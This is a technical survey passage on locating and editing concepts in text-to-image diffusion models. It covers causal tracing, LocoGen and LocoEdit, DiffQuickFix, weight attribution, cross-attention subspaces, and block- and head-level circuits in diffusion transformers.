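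Suppose each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds to a "Van Gogh" signal, and the style becomes visible when the signal reaches 6. Layers 8 and 9 add 3 each, and the other 14 add 0.25 each.

| Layers that receive "Van Gogh" | Signal | Style visible? |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 9.5 | Yes |
| All except 8 | 6.5 | Yes |
| All except 8 and 9 | 3.5 | No |
| Only 8 | 3.0 | No |
| Only 8 and 9 | 6.0 | Yes |

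In this example, restoring one layer at a time never produces a visible Van Gogh style, so tracing would identify no cross-attention layer as causal. LocoGen would find nothing at a width of one but would find layers 8 and 9 at a width of two, as it did in practice. The numbers are invented, but the idea could be checked directly by restoring both layers together in the corrupted run, which should bring the style back.

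Causal tracing also compares cross-attention layers with self-attention and residual layers, whereas LocoGen compares cross-attention layers only with one another. Self-attention and residual layers can carry information about the whole partly denoised image, so restoring their activations can recover more of it. LocoGen can show which cross-attention layers give the prompt's mention of Van Gogh the most influence, but not which layers turn that mention into brushstrokes.

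Basu, Rezaei and colleagues explain the difference by saying that causal tracing measures indirect effects and LocoGen measures direct ones. They use "direct" loosely, because all the later layers and denoising steps recompute their outputs after a swap. LocoGen therefore measures the total effect of changing the input to a few layers. It differs from tracing in which layers it changes and in which direction.

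Later summaries can hide the disagreement. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) cites both studies for the view that cross-attention brings in the prompt's meaning while self-attention mainly handles layout. That view fits LocoGen's findings, but the first study concluded nearly the opposite.

### DiffQuickFix

Each study turned its location into a closed-form edit. DiffQuickFix, from the first study, changes the output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, it makes the layer treat "Van Gogh" as it treats "painting". Let $W'$ be the original matrix, $k_i$ the vector that enters it at the last subject token of the $i$-th unwanted phrase, and $v_i$ the vector it produces for the replacement phrase. The new matrix minimizes

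$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

For a single phrase this simplifies to

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^T}{\lambda + k^T k}$$

which is a rank-one change, like ROME's edit of a fact in GPT. If $k^Tk$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1, the output for "Van Gogh" moves four fifths of the way to the output for "painting".

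Unlike ROME, DiffQuickFix uses no statistics from ordinary text, so it needs no data but has less protection against side effects. It also uses the value vector the layer already produces for "painting" instead of searching for a good one, as ROME does.

An edit took about a second, compared with six minutes or more for two fine-tuning methods that lowered the CLIP score by a similar amount. The paper claims a thousandfold speed-up, but these times imply a few hundredfold. The method could remove ten styles and objects at once, and it could also update facts. When the researchers replaced Donald Trump with Joe Biden as the US president, the CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

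### LocoEdit

LocoEdit, from the second study, edits the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen selects. Write the text vectors as rows, so that $X_{\text{orig}}$ holds the last-subject-token vectors of prompts with the unwanted attribute, and $X_{\text{target}}$ those of matching prompts without it. If $\hat W$ is the original key matrix, the new one minimizes

$$\lVert X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} \hat W \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - \hat W \rVert^2$$

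and the solution is

$$W = \big(X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{target}} \hat W + \lambda \hat W\big)$$

The value matrix is edited in the same way. Afterwards, the selected layers compute nearly the same keys and values for "Van Gogh" as they used to compute for a plain painting. The text vectors don't change between denoising steps, so one edit covers every step.

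LocoEdit removed styles, altered trademarked characters such as Snoopy and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. Its effect on style was weaker in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit matched earlier methods on style, did better than DiffQuickFix on facts and slightly worse on objects. With objects, it tended to change some features of a character instead of replacing it. It also corrected some facts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 that DiffQuickFix had failed to update.

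Side effects on ordinary prompts were small. On 320 such prompts, the unedited model had a CLIP score of 30.04 (apparently cosine similarity times 100). After LocoEdit it scored 29.99 for style edits and 29.40 for object edits, compared with 29.61 and 29.32 after DiffQuickFix.

DeepFloyd was the one model where editing clearly failed. Prompt swaps changed its pictures as intended, but edits at the same layers produced meaningless images. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to its text encoder, T5. CLIP's attention runs only backwards, so the last subject token gathers most of the information about the subject. T5 attends in both directions, so other tokens carry some of that information, and LocoEdit doesn't change how the layers treat them. This explains why a swap, which replaces every token, could work where an edit does not. It explains the meaningless images less well, because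 an incomplete edit would more likely leave Van Gogh's style in place than ruin the picture.

LocoGen's search also relies on a fixed text embedding, which models with joint attention don't have. To choose layers for LocoEdit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) instead zeroed the key and value projections in three consecutive layers at a time and measured the drop in CLIP score on 100 random captions. It selected layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. Because the captions were random, this test measures where text matters in general, which may not be where a particular concept matters.

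### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Basu, Zhao and colleagues took the success of DiffQuickFix as support for their tracing result. Editing the encoder's first self-attention layer removed the unwanted concept, while the same edit at any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not. This appears to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing is little help in choosing where to edit a fact in GPT.

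The two tests differed, though. Hase and colleagues tested whether differences between individual facts predict the best layer to edit for each, but Stable Diffusion's text encoder has one site for everything, so there are no such differences to test. The edits also differed. ROME searches for a value vector, which lets it succeed at many layers, whereas DiffQuickFix replaces one layer's usual output at one token, much as tracing restores it. DiffQuickFix and tracing may both fail at later layers for the same reason, that information about the subject's name has already spread to other tokens. This makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

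LocoEdit has a similar problem. LocoGen feeds "a painting" to a few layers, and LocoEdit changes the weights of those layers so that they respond to "Van Gogh" as if it were "a painting". The edit is close to a permanent version of the swap, so when it works, it mainly shows that the formula reproduces the swap well. A more informative test would edit style at the layers for objects, and vice versa. The second study instead compared local edits with edits to all layers, and showed some pictures of objects and facts in which the local edit did better.

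DeepFloyd is a counterexample in the other direction, since LocoGen found a location there that LocoEdit could not use.

Both edits change how the network processes a name. They leave the rest of the UNet unchanged, including whatever produces the brushwork, so a differently worded prompt might still activate it. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, tested this for UCE, a related method that also rewrites cross-attention weights with a closed-form solution. They used UCE to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 229. On prompts designed to get around such edits, it fell only from 1,941 to 971. An edit to cross-attention can therefore suppress a concept fairly well under ordinary prompts while leaving much of the model's ability to draw it.

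### Scoring single weights

If reading a name and drawing the concept are separate, one might look for the concept in the weights themselves. Nguyen and colleagues scored every weight in a UNet by estimating what would happen if it were zero. Let $J$ measure how strongly the model expresses a concept. To first order, setting a weight $w_i$ to zero lowers $J$ by

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

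This applies the idea behind attribution patching to weights instead of activations. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas fitting the same scores by regression would need a very large number of generations with random weights removed. In 1,000 random ablations, Nguyen and colleagues found that the estimates correlated well with the true changes in $J$.

For concept removal, $J$ is the squared distance between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. If that distance is zero for the prompt "parachute", the word has no effect on the picture. The measure is differentiable and doesn't require a finished picture, so it avoids the thresholds that complicated causal tracing.

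Positive scores mark weights that help to produce the concept. Nguyen and colleagues set the top 0.1 percent to zero for each of ten object classes and had an image classifier check the pictures. They also compared different parts of the UNet, with these average results:

| Where they removed weights | Erased class recognized (%) | Other classes recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2 | 78.2 |
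| Feed-forward (MLP) layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

Only the MLP layers allowed fairly clean removal. Cross-attention did badly on both counts, probably because every prompt passes through the same weights there. This is consistent with LocoGen, which changes a layer's text input but not its weights. A layer can be the right place to intercept the word "parachute" even if none of its weights are specific to parachutes.

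Negative scores mark weights that suppress a concept. Nguyen and colleagues found these weights using the training loss on five pictures of each class. Removing the weights raised the share of recognizable cassette players from 7.2 to 27.6 percent and of chain saws from 69.0 to 98.2 percent, with small drops for other classes. Causal tracing would miss such weights because it identifies only layers that restore a concept.

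Nguyen and colleagues call their finding localization and contrast it with the first study's claim that knowledge is distributed. The two are compatible because the weights Nguyen's method removes are few but spread over much of the UNet. It takes a small share from each row of each layer it edits.

The removal was also incomplete. Attacks that use the edited model's weights to search for prompts still recovered nudity in 68 to 69 percent of attempts and churches in 40 to 48 percent. These rates are mostly lower than UCE's, but they don't fit well with the claim that removing a concept's weights removes the concept. Concepts shared weights too, so erasing Rembrandt's style affected Caravaggio's.

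*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies attribution patching to activations, using two generated pictures that differ in some attribute. It swaps the 4 to 32 highest-scoring components from one run into the other and compares the result with that of swapping random components. In its example pictures, the output became more like the picture that supplied the components.

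### Subspaces of cross-attention

Cross-attention weights that are used for every prompt may still treat concepts separately if different concepts use different directions. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues had looked for a similar separation in single coordinates of the key and value vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they ranked 1,280 coordinates by how much their values differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Zeroing 50 or 100 of them weakened the artist's style, though zeroing more also lowered image quality. But Nanda pointed out that a single coordinate of a value vector need not mean anything.

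Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid this problem by analysing the OV circuit as a whole. They apply singular value decomposition to each head's OV matrix in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For a text vector $\tau$, this splits the head's output, before attention weighting, into

$$W_{OV}\,\tau = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot \tau)\, v_i$$

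Each term reads one direction $u_i$ of the text embedding and writes one direction $v_i$ into the image stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the terms for Van Gogh, they average the token vectors of "a mountain" and of "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and call the averages $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$. A term's score is the absolute value of

$$\sigma_i\,\big(u_i \cdot \bar c_{\text{concept}} - u_i \cdot \bar c_{\text{base}}\big)$$

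For example, a term with strength 2 and projections of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 1.0. The score depends only on the weights and the two prompts, so computing it doesn't require generating an image. This works only because the UNet's text vectors are fixed.

Bae and colleagues then tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring terms for a concept. Removing the top 15 to 20 percent eliminated the concept from the pictures and left the rest of the scene largely intact, but removing more than 30 percent could damage the whole picture. They also generated pictures from the selected terms alone. The pictures for artists showed patterns of brushwork without a scene, and those for neon light showed glowing outlines. Those for nudity showed complete human figures, so that concept did not separate from its subject in the same way.

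The terms that mattered often did not have the largest $\sigma_i$, so a head's strongest directions are a poor guide to what it does for a given concept. Different concepts mostly selected different terms, although Van Gogh and Monet overlapped. As with the single weights, the selection is limited to particular terms but not to particular layers. Bae and colleagues rank terms from all the heads together, so a concept's terms can come from cross-attention layers anywhere in the UNet, including those that LocoGen would leave unchanged.

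## Locating concepts in the blocks of diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer is easier to search than a UNet in one respect, because its blocks share a layout, and in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX every block has access to the text. Zarei and colleagues used this to find which blocks of these three models bring a given concept into a picture. They ranked the blocks by how much the concept's words contribute to the image patches, using a measure based on the transformer circuits framework. They then withheld those words from the top-ranked blocks to see whether the concept disappeared.

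### Attention contribution

Let $t_j$ be the vector of text token $j$ as it enters a block, and let $A_{ij}^h$ be the attention that image patch $i$ gives to that token in head $h$. The token's attention contribution to the patch is

$$c_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_j \Big\rVert$$

This is value-weighted attention, except that it uses the output of the OV circuit instead of the value vector and sums across heads before taking the length. Kobayashi and colleagues argued for this kind of measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) because attention weights alone don't measure how a head transforms its input vector.

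As an example, we can compare the words "the" and "Gogh" in a prompt, using a block with two heads and a two-dimensional stream. The other tokens receive the rest of the attention.

| Token | Head 1: weight and OV output | Head 2: weight and OV output | Sum of weighted outputs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.6, (1, 0) | 0.6, (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| "Gogh" | 0.1, (3, 0) | 0.2, (0, 2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

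"The" gets four times as much attention as "Gogh" but contributes less, because its OV outputs are short and the two heads write nearly opposite vectors, which mostly cancel. The heads' vectors have to be summed before the length is taken, since adding their separate lengths would give 1.27 for "the" and 0.70 for "Gogh" and wrongly rank "the" above "Gogh".

The measure still has limitations. It gives the size of what a token writes but not its direction, so a large write counts in full even if later blocks erase it or make no use of it. It also doesn't account for the length of the patch vector being written to. A write of length 0.5 changes a vector of length 2 much more than it changes a vector of length 50, which makes early and late blocks harder to compare.

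### From a ranking to a test

For their experiments, Zarei and colleagues built a dataset called LOCK, with six categories of knowledge: artists' styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. Its prompts allow comparisons between a scene with the concept and the same scene without it. The procedure for one concept is as follows:

1. Generate pictures from prompts that name the concept, and record the attention contribution of the concept's own tokens in every block.
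2. Average these contributions into one number per block and rank the blocks.
3. Generate the pictures again, but give the top $K$ blocks the text of the matching prompt without the concept. The other blocks keep the original text.
4. Check whether the concept still appears.

The last two steps resemble LocoGen, which Basu and colleagues designed for UNets. However, the ranking replaces LocoGen's search over windows, and the chosen blocks need not be adjacent.

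How to carry out the third step depends on the model. In PixArt-α, the text embedding is the same in every block, so one can give the chosen cross-attention layers a different embedding. SANA has the same kind of cross-attention.

FLUX updates its text tokens in every block, so the text encoder's embedding of "a painting" is the wrong input for block 20. Zarei and colleagues therefore also run the model on the concept-free prompt and use the text tokens from that run to overwrite those in the chosen blocks. In the single-stream blocks, where text and image share weights, they overwrite the text positions.

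The replacement isolates the concept less well in FLUX for two reasons. The imported text tokens already contain information from the different image forming in the second run. And if the experimenter replaces only the tokens, the pooled CLIP vector still encodes "Van Gogh".

### What the replacement removed

The three models differed in how many blocks held the knowledge, which was concentrated in a few blocks of SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. Even in PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from 4 of the 28 blocks removed the style for about 80 percent of artists.

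In FLUX, knowledge of animals was also spread across more blocks than knowledge of copyrighted characters, so removing an animal took more blocks. One possible reason is that a character depends on a single name, while much of what makes a picture of a panther also comes from related words and the scene. Animals may also stay recognizable after more damage than characters do. A panther with a few details wrong still looks like a panther, but the same damage to Batman could leave a generic man in a cape.

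Zarei and colleagues compared the ranking with a brute-force search that tried sets of blocks directly and kept the best. For styles, the blocks found by the search lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, and those chosen by the ranking lowered it by 0.0194, about 84 percent as much. The search required about 28 times as much computation.

The result of 0.0232 may not be the best possible, because the search covered only 28 windows of adjacent blocks, while there are 20,475 ways to choose four blocks out of 28.

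The study also applied the ranking to fine-tuning for personalization, which teaches the model a new subject from a few photographs, and for unlearning, which trains it to stop producing something. In both cases, training only the localized blocks was more efficient than training the whole model, did the task better and disturbed unrelated content less.

### The missing control

Zarei and colleagues do not report the effect of withholding the concept from the same number of randomly chosen blocks. Without that comparison, the 80 percent figure shows that withholding it from the top four blocks is enough to remove most styles, but not that those blocks matter more than others. If style needs a strong signal from the text, as in the threshold example for Stable Diffusion, withholding the concept from any four blocks might remove the style fairly often.

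The brute-force search could provide part of the answer. A drop of 0.0194 in the CLIP score would be good evidence for the ranking if most of the 28 windows lowered the score by around 0.005, but the ranking would add little if most lowered it by 0.015.

The fine-tuning results have the same gap, since they are compared only with tuning the whole model. Training fewer weights usually takes less compute and often harms the model's other outputs less, regardless of which weights are trained. A fair test would compare fine-tuning the selected blocks with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen blocks.

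A control for the concept would be just as useful. One could withhold "Batman" from the blocks ranked highest for Van Gogh and check whether Batman also disappears from the image. If he does, those blocks are where the model processes text in general.

There is some reason to suspect that different concepts share the same blocks. In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image block by block with 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations. The three attributes followed much the same curve across the blocks, so the researchers used one set of blocks for all three. Colours and shapes are more general than named concepts such as Van Gogh or Batman, which could still have their own blocks, but the result makes it more important to check whether they do.

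### Reading a name and knowing what it looks like

Even with perfect controls, the replacement test would locate only the blocks where the concept's name affects the image. Concluding that these blocks store the concept requires a further inference.

Suppose cross-attention in block 5 writes a vector meaning "Van Gogh" into the image patches, and the MLP layers in blocks 6 to 20 turn this vector into swirling brushstrokes. Block 5 would have the largest attention contribution, and withholding the name there would remove the style, even though block 5 would contain none of the knowledge of what a Van Gogh looks like. A block whose MLP held most of that knowledge would rank last if its attention took little information from the text.

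The replacement test shows which blocks control the concept through their text input. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not show which blocks store the concept, in the sense used for facts in GPT. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but its success does not show storage either, because the work on fact editing showed that editing a layer can change an answer that the layer never stored.

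*TexTailor* compares removing each whole block with keeping it and replacing its text input with zeros. The researchers scored the resulting pictures by having a vision-language model answer questions about them and by measuring their similarity to the original picture.

Removing a middle block usually did little harm, but removing one of the first few or last few blocks did a lot. Zeroing the text was more disruptive than removing the block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks, though it hardly affected the CLIP score in late blocks. Qwen-Image was more robust and was affected mainly by changes to its first or last few blocks.

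Removing an early block's weights does less damage than cutting off its text. This suggests that the effect depends on the supply of text, which later blocks can still use when one block is missing. If the block mattered because its own weights held the knowledge, removing them should do at least as much damage as cutting off the text.

However, the difference between zeroing the text tokens and removing a block may have a less interesting explanation. Text tokens in these models have a residual stream, so zeroing them at block 5 also leaves blocks 6 onwards with almost no text information, unless the experimenter puts the original text back. Removing block 5 leaves that stream intact. The comparison may therefore be between damaging one block and depriving all the later ones of text, which would also explain why zeroing does the most damage in early blocks.

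The same study found a practical use for blocks where text strongly affects the image. Amplifying the text in selected blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised its score on GenEval, which tests whether images match the requested objects and attributes, from 66.4 to 71.6 without any training. This again shows that the blocks can be used to control the image, which doesn't require them to store anything.

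### Template tokens

The ranking by attention contribution also assumes that a concept's influence comes from the concept's own tokens. The strongest reason to doubt this comes from Li and colleagues' July 2026 work on Qwen-Image. In that model, the prompt's meaning enters the image patches in the first block, and five template tokens then receive it from the patches. Li and colleagues call these tokens "implicit semantic registers" and argue that they maintain the object's identity in the later blocks.

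The pattern of attention holds across models. On short prompts from GenEval, the five tokens received 19 percent of the attention from image patches, while the prompt's words received under 5 percent. On prompts ten times as long, the words received more in total, but a template token still received about seven times as much as a word. In FLUX.2, a newer model whose text encoder also uses a chat format, template tokens received 92 percent of the attention from patches to text.

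Tokens that attract this much attention are called attention sinks, and in many models they do little. The evidence that these sinks matter comes from interventions, including a head-pruning experiment with a random control, which the block study lacks. Li and colleagues disabled 288 of the model's 1,440 heads during the last 80 percent of the denoising steps, choosing the heads in three ways.

| Heads disabled | GenEval | HPSv3 (predicted human preference) |
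|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| Those attending most to the prompt's words | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| Those attending most to the template tokens | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Disabling the heads that attend most to the prompt has little effect on the image, and disabling those that attend to the template tokens has more. Disabling randomly chosen heads does far more damage than either. A likely reason is that a random selection includes what the study calls rendering heads, in which image patches attend to one another. Disabling even a small fraction of these breaks the picture into a mosaic.

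The pruning also starts only after the first fifth of the steps, because the early steps are more sensitive and determine which object the picture will show. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without the prompt-reading heads once the object is determined, which is a weaker result than the paper's claim that these heads are "causally inert".

The evidence that template tokens store an object's identity is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues turned an apple into a banana by copying attention heads between runs, but they copied each head's queries, keys and values at every position, including the image patches. The copied values therefore included information about the banana already forming in the image.

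An experiment in the paper's appendix tests the template tokens and the prompt's words separately. When the researchers copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values, the apple was disrupted after a fraction of the blocks had been changed. When they copied only those of the prompt's words, the apple remained until nearly all the blocks had been changed. A banana didn't appear in either case, and the picture drifted towards the portrait that the model generates from an empty prompt. The apple's identity thus depends on the template tokens, but those tokens can't supply a new identity by themselves. The researchers accept that part of the identity is in the prompt's words and particularly in the image patches.

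The heads that did most to turn the apple into a banana were concentrated in the first and last blocks. Of about 270 such heads, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten and 96 in the forty between. Copying only the early heads changed the fruit cleanly, copying only the middle heads changed almost nothing, and copying only the late heads changed the fruit with visible distortion. So there is some localization by block in Qwen-Image, but it concerns when the model determines the object, and the evidence comes from one pair of prompts and a few further examples.

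### Whether this undermines the block rankings

Zarei and colleagues did not study Qwen-Image, and the problem affects the three models they did study to different degrees. In PixArt-α and SANA, the network never updates the text tokens, so no token can pick up the concept from the picture. A token other than "Gogh" can carry the style only if the text encoder added the style to that token.

FLUX.1 updates its text tokens. It uses meaningless padding tokens to fill short prompts up to a fixed length, and it has no chat template. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested whether the padding tokens take on a role during denoising in FLUX.1[schnell]. Before every attention block and at every step, the researchers replaced either the prompt's words or the padding with "clean" padding from a run with no prompt.

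| Text tokens left from the original run | CLIP score with the prompt | CLIP similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Only the prompt's words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Only the padding | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The words alone were enough to produce an image that matched the prompt, but the padding had clearly acquired some of the prompt's content. In one example, the padding from a prompt about a raccoon in a cosy living room produced a cosy picture that otherwise fitted the prompt poorly. *Padding Tone* suggests that padding holds extra visual information, while the meaning stays mostly in the words.

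In FLUX.1, a ranking based on the concept's own tokens probably misses little for an object such as Batman. It could miss more for a style, because the padding seems to pick up mood and visual manner. The replacement step is less affected than the ranking because it overwrites the whole text branch, including the padding.

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked all attention to the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3. Over 553 prompts, the CLIP score fell by 0.0005, well within the 0.002 they had set as negligible. Blocking the top token in three layers at once made no significant difference either. Nearly all the blocked tokens were text tokens, though they do not identify which ones.

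The blocking did change the pictures. In a stricter version of the test, Wu and Summa blocked one token for all heads in the layer. Blocking the most-attended token changed the picture by 0.35 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, while blocking a random token changed it by 0.05. The most-attended tokens affect how the picture turns out, but the picture can match the prompt without them. Blocking ten or more of them also lowered predicted human preference more than random blocking did, while the CLIP score held steady.

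Differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the Qwen-Image result, in which the most-attended text tokens preserve the apple's identity. The interventions differed considerably in strength. Wu and Summa changed one to three layers, so the others could still supply the same information, as in the OR arrangement, whereas Li and colleagues changed many blocks cumulatively. Stable Diffusion 3 also has no chat template, so its sinks may have a different function. A CLIP score averaged over hundreds of pictures can also miss errors in details such as the number of objects.

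The two studies agree that how much attention a token receives, or how much a head attends to the prompt, is a poor guide to whether that token or head is necessary. Attention contribution is a better measure than raw attention because it includes the OV output, but it still doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses what a head writes. In Qwen-Image, one could rank heads by the attention contribution of the prompt's words and test whether the top heads are as dispensable as those that merely attend to the words.

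### Feed-forward layers as a visual vocabulary

If attention brings in the concept's name, the MLP is the obvious candidate for storing its appearance. Papers on diffusion transformers usually call the MLP the feed-forward layer. *FocusDiT* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states this storage role as fact. It describes the layer as a key-value vocabulary whose values hold "visual semantical knowledge" and from which each image patch retrieves the relevant entries. This description comes from the 2020 work on language models as key-value memories.

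One study examined 100 samples generated with PixArt-α and recorded which neurons had a positive activation for each patch. Some groups of neurons were active more often for particular content, such as animals, and many neurons in the early and late layers were rarely active.

Counts like these show that activity varies with content, which would be true of almost any layer in a working generator. In these counts, a barely positive activation matters as much as a large one. Fang and colleagues did not remove single entries to test whether, for example, animals became harder to draw, and they did not examine what the values contribute to the layer's output. The language-model study they build on examined both keys and values.

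Results from the same paper make it less likely that each block has a simple vocabulary. Fang and colleagues trained a model that learns to turn down a feed-forward layer's output for patches that don't need it. After training, they could delete eight feed-forward layers, 12 percent of the model's parameters, with no significant loss of quality. The training may have encouraged this by letting the model switch those layers off, so the result is weaker evidence about PixArt-α.

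They also tried splitting each feed-forward layer into a small part of its own and a large part that every block shares. The best version shared three quarters of the layer. With the learned masks, it reached a slightly better FID than the ordinary design after equal training (30.6 against 31.3). FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Any knowledge in the shared weights is available to every block, but the patches activate different shared entries in different blocks.

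Better evidence for the general idea comes from UNets, where Nguyen and colleagues erased object classes most cleanly by zeroing weights in the MLP layers. A similar test in PixArt-α could settle much of the question about storage. Researchers would zero the highest-scoring feed-forward weights for Van Gogh, first in the blocks that rank highest for attention contribution and then, in a separate run, in the other blocks. If the style survived the first run and disappeared in the second, the blocks where attention to his name contributes most would not be the ones that store his style.

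## Attention-head circuits in small diffusion transformers

Ranking blocks by attention contribution shows roughly where in the model a word affects the image, but not how the model uses the word. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, CVPR 2026) traces this head by head in small models trained only to place two shapes in a stated spatial relation. Large image generators often fail at this task. Given a prompt for a red square to the left of a blue circle, they may swap the two shapes or merge them. The paper reports that models with different text encoders can place shapes equally well using different circuits.

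### Two shapes on a grey background

The training set has 10,000 pictures, each 128 by 128 pixels. Each shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, at random positions on a plain grey background. A program compares the centres of the shapes and writes a caption with one of eight relations: above, below, left, right and the four diagonals. If the shapes overlap noticeably, the caption uses "in front of" or "behind" instead. The wording varies (e.g. "higher than" instead of "above"), and each colour word is missing half the time.

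The models follow PixArt's design and divide the compressed picture into an 8-by-8 grid of 64 patches. The largest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream of width 768, and the smallest has three layers with three heads each and a width of 192.

The generated pictures are so simple that the researchers could evaluate them with an image-processing program instead of a CLIP score. The program finds the shapes in each picture, identifies them by their corners, reads their colours and compares their centres.

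The main models differed only in their text encoder. One group used T5, and another used random embeddings, which give each token a fixed random vector, about as long as a T5 vector, plus a code for its position in the sentence. The vector for "left" therefore contains no information about the words around it. The researchers also tried CLIP and random embeddings without the position code. The table gives results for 12-layer models as percentages of generated pictures.

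| Text encoder | Right shapes in the right colours | Relation also right | Relation right with "the" before the second shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with positions | 85.5 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Random, without positions | 41.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 77.2 | 75.9 | 78.2 |

Wang, Fan and Pan call the accuracy near-perfect, which is true of object placement. When the models with T5 or position-coded random embeddings drew the right objects, they put them in the right relation about 99 percent of the time. Most of the models' errors were failures to draw the right objects.

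The model without position codes cannot use word order. It receives the same set of vectors for "red square is left of blue circle", "blue circle is left of red square", and the same two captions with the colours swapped. It should therefore get the colours right about half the time and, when it does, the relation right about half the time. The results closely match this prediction.

### From millions of maps to one table

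To find the heads involved, the researchers generated 49 pictures per prompt, each in 14 denoising steps, and recorded the passes with and without the prompt. The 144 cross-attention heads produced 197,568 attention maps per prompt, or about 19 million for the 96 prompts they examined.

Averaging these maps directly would blur them, because the shapes are in different places in each picture. The researchers instead located the shapes in each finished picture and measured, for example, how much attention the patches that became the square had paid to the word "left" at each denoising step. This gives each head one number per step for each pairing of an image region with a group of words. Taking the mean or maximum over steps reduces the numbers for each pairing to a table with one row per layer and one column per head.

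A few heads stood out in the models with position-coded random embeddings. The experiments on attention sinks showed that high attention doesn't establish that a head matters, so the researchers also examined the weights of these heads and then removed the heads.

### A relation head and an object head

In the 12-layer model, the patches that became the first-named shape attended to the relation word through head 8 of layer 2, the relation head. Its QK circuit matches the word to positions on the canvas. PixArt adds a fixed position vector $p_s$ to the residual stream at each patch $s$, so one can compute the attention score between that position and a relation vector $v$ from the weights alone:

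$$\Phi(s) = p_s^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, v$$

This leaves out the rest of the patch's content, on the assumption that the position vector accounts for most of the spatial pattern. The 64 scores form an 8 by 8 map. If the head represents "left" as a direction, the scores should fall steadily from left to right.

Wang, Fan and Pan test this by comparing the map with a ramp. If $d$ is the unit vector for a direction and $(x, y)$ the coordinates of a patch, the ramp is $T = d_x x + d_y y$. After subtracting the mean from both, they compute the cosine between them:

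$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Phi, T \rangle}{\lVert \Phi \rVert\, \lVert T \rVert}$$

For example, in a single row of four patches at $x = -1, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 1$, the ramp for "left" is $(1, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -1)$. If the head's scores are $(3, 2, 0, -1)$, subtracting their mean gives $(2, 1, -1, -2)$, and the cosine is 0.99. The same scores in reverse order would give −0.99. Averaging this cosine over the eight relations gives a single number for each head, without generating any images.

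Patches on the left of the canvas therefore attend strongly to the word "left", and the head's OV circuit writes a tag on those patches that in effect means "the first shape goes here". Head 3 of layer 4, the object head, then reads the tag, so tagged patches attend to the word for the first shape, such as "square". The head writes information to these patches that later computation uses to draw the shape.

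This is Q-composition, the only kind that a fixed text embedding allows, whereas induction heads in language models usually rely on K-composition.

To check the connection, the researchers built artificial inputs for the object head from position vectors and the relation head's output. Patches with the tag attended to "square", while position vectors alone produced no clear pattern. The tag is therefore enough to direct the object head's attention, although the researchers measured only attention in this experiment, not finished pictures.

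Removing the relation head cut relation accuracy from 67 to 33 percent, and removing the object head cut shape accuracy from 90 to 76 percent. Neither head is solely responsible for its function, since relation accuracy stayed well above the 12.5 percent expected from random placement and most shapes were still correct.

The circuit also converts a relation between two objects into a bias toward part of the canvas. In the training pictures, a square can be left of a circle even when both are in the right half, but a head can satisfy the caption by placing the first shape on the left, without using the other shape's position.

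Similar relation heads appeared in two smaller models, each with six layers. The three-layer model had none, and its relation accuracy was about 5 percent on the stricter of the two measures. This is weak evidence that the head is necessary, because that model also drew the correct pair of shapes only 36 percent of the time.

### One token with the whole sentence in it

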